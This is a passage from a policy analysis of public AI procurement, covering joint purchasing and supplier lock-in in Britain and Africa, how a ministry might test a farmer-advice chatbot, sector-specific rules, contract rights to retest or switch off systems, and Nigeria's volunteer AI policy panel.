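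A discount does not remove lock-in, though. Suppose joint buying cuts the rival's price in the earlier example from 80 to 70. The most the present supplier can charge falls from about 103 to 93, which is still 23 more than the rival's price. Halving the switching cost would cut that margin to about 12. Joint buyers would therefore benefit from bargaining over data formats and exit terms as well as price. Choosing the same product also carries a risk, because a buyer that leaves later may lose compatibility with the rest.

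The British government has struggled to use this buying power. It negotiates with large suppliers as a single customer, but the National Audit Office found that the government lacked data on what departments would need. Its three-year agreement with Microsoft was mostly about volume discounts. When the agreement expired in April 2024, the two sides had not agreed new terms, so they extended the old ones for a short period.

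The government then set up a joint centre for digital purchasing, which was to start with 24 experts. In May 2026 officials marked six of the Public Accounts Committee's recommendations on technology suppliers as closed in the *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Cabinet Office* (2026). The committee objected in its *Letter to the Permanent Secretary at the Cabinet Office* (2026) that several had not been fully carried out.

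African governments could also buy AI jointly. Zawya's *Why no African country will be self-sufficient in AI* recommends this, along with open standards and credible ways to leave a supplier, because no African country can shape the AI market alone. But large joint contracts can exclude local companies. Research ICT Africa's *Procurement as a justice failure* argues that bundled contracts and demands for a long track record keep small African firms out of AI markets. Governments could agree on common terms and tests but divide the work into smaller contracts, if someone can coordinate them.

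A central purchasing body also gains a lot of power, because its choice of system can become a rule for every office that has to use it. Sanchez-Graells (2023), in *Procurement centralisation, digital technologies and competition*, therefore calls for mandatory requirements and outside oversight. Joint purchasing looks more promising as a way to share expertise and secure good terms than to get discounts.

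### What a buyer should test

The post recommends that regulators and developers work together to check the quality and inclusiveness of data and models before general use. It does not say what they should test. Alayande reports Adams's classification of the risks of generative AI in LMICs, which could serve as a starting point. It has three levels:

- **System:** bias, breaches of privacy, security flaws and confident but invented answers.
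- **Structural:** wider social and economic inequality, for example through marginalisation or job losses.
- **Social values:** damage to democratic or social views through misinformation, polarisation and deepfakes.

Suppose an agriculture ministry wants to buy a chatbot that advises farmers. Local agronomists could test it by writing several hundred questions about local crops in the languages farmers speak. They could count the wrong answers separately for each language and region, because a chatbot that is right 90 percent of the time overall may be right only half the time in a minority language. Security staff could also check whether one farmer can get the chatbot to reveal another farmer's details.

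Measuring structural harm requires a field trial. A chatbot may give perfect answers and still widen the gap between farmers with smartphones and those without, especially if the ministry dismisses the advisers who visit villages. The ministry could introduce the chatbot in some districts first and compare harvests and access to advice between richer and poorer farmers. Harm to social values is harder to measure before launch. Testers could ask the chatbot about disputed land reforms and look for political slant or false claims, but they could not predict every way people would use it during an election.

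Alayande's post also favours rules for each sector over restrictions on particular models. The same language model might be harmless when drafting a notice about road repairs but dangerous when recommending a dose of medicine. Banning the model would prevent both uses, while a sector rule could allow the first and require a clinical trial for the second. But sector rules need regulators who understand both the sector and the technology, and many developing countries have no unit that oversees AI. In health, a country could borrow tests from the international benchmarking process the post mentions, which involves the World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union.

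The last check is human moderation, and the post says AI developers should specify their own arrangements for it. A buyer should ask who will review the system's output, whether they can overrule it and how much time they will have, since one clerk who must approve a thousand answers a day will catch few mistakes.

Checks at the time of purchase are not enough, since a supplier may later update the model or a ministry may use it for something new. Techpoint Africa warns that a system can meet every procurement requirement and still leave a government unable to see, control or stop it once it is in use. The contract should therefore give the buyer access to records of the system's performance, notice of major changes and the right to retest it. It should also allow the ministry to switch the system off, which is practical only if staff can do the work without it.

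### Nigeria's 63 experts

Alayande cites Nigeria's National Information Technology Development Agency as an example of how regulators and developers can work together. The agency called for volunteers at home and abroad to help draft a national AI policy, received more than 350 applications and worked with a team of 63 industry experts. Calling for volunteers abroad was useful because the agency could draw on Nigerians who had left the country, and according to Alayande, American and European companies hire away many of Africa's data scientists.

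The example fits Alayande's recommendation only loosely. He offers it as a case of validating data and models, but drafting a policy does not involve testing either. Industry experts may also have an interest in lenient rules or rules that suit their own products, so an agency that uses them should publish their business ties.

The Nigerian government later published a draft National AI Strategy in August 2024. Techpoint Africa counts Nigeria among the countries already shaping AI governance through data protection laws, digital strategies and early AI frameworks, and says the harder problem is controlling systems after ministries start to use them. A volunteer panel could also help with that if the agency asked its members to test the systems ministries buy and gave them access to the results.
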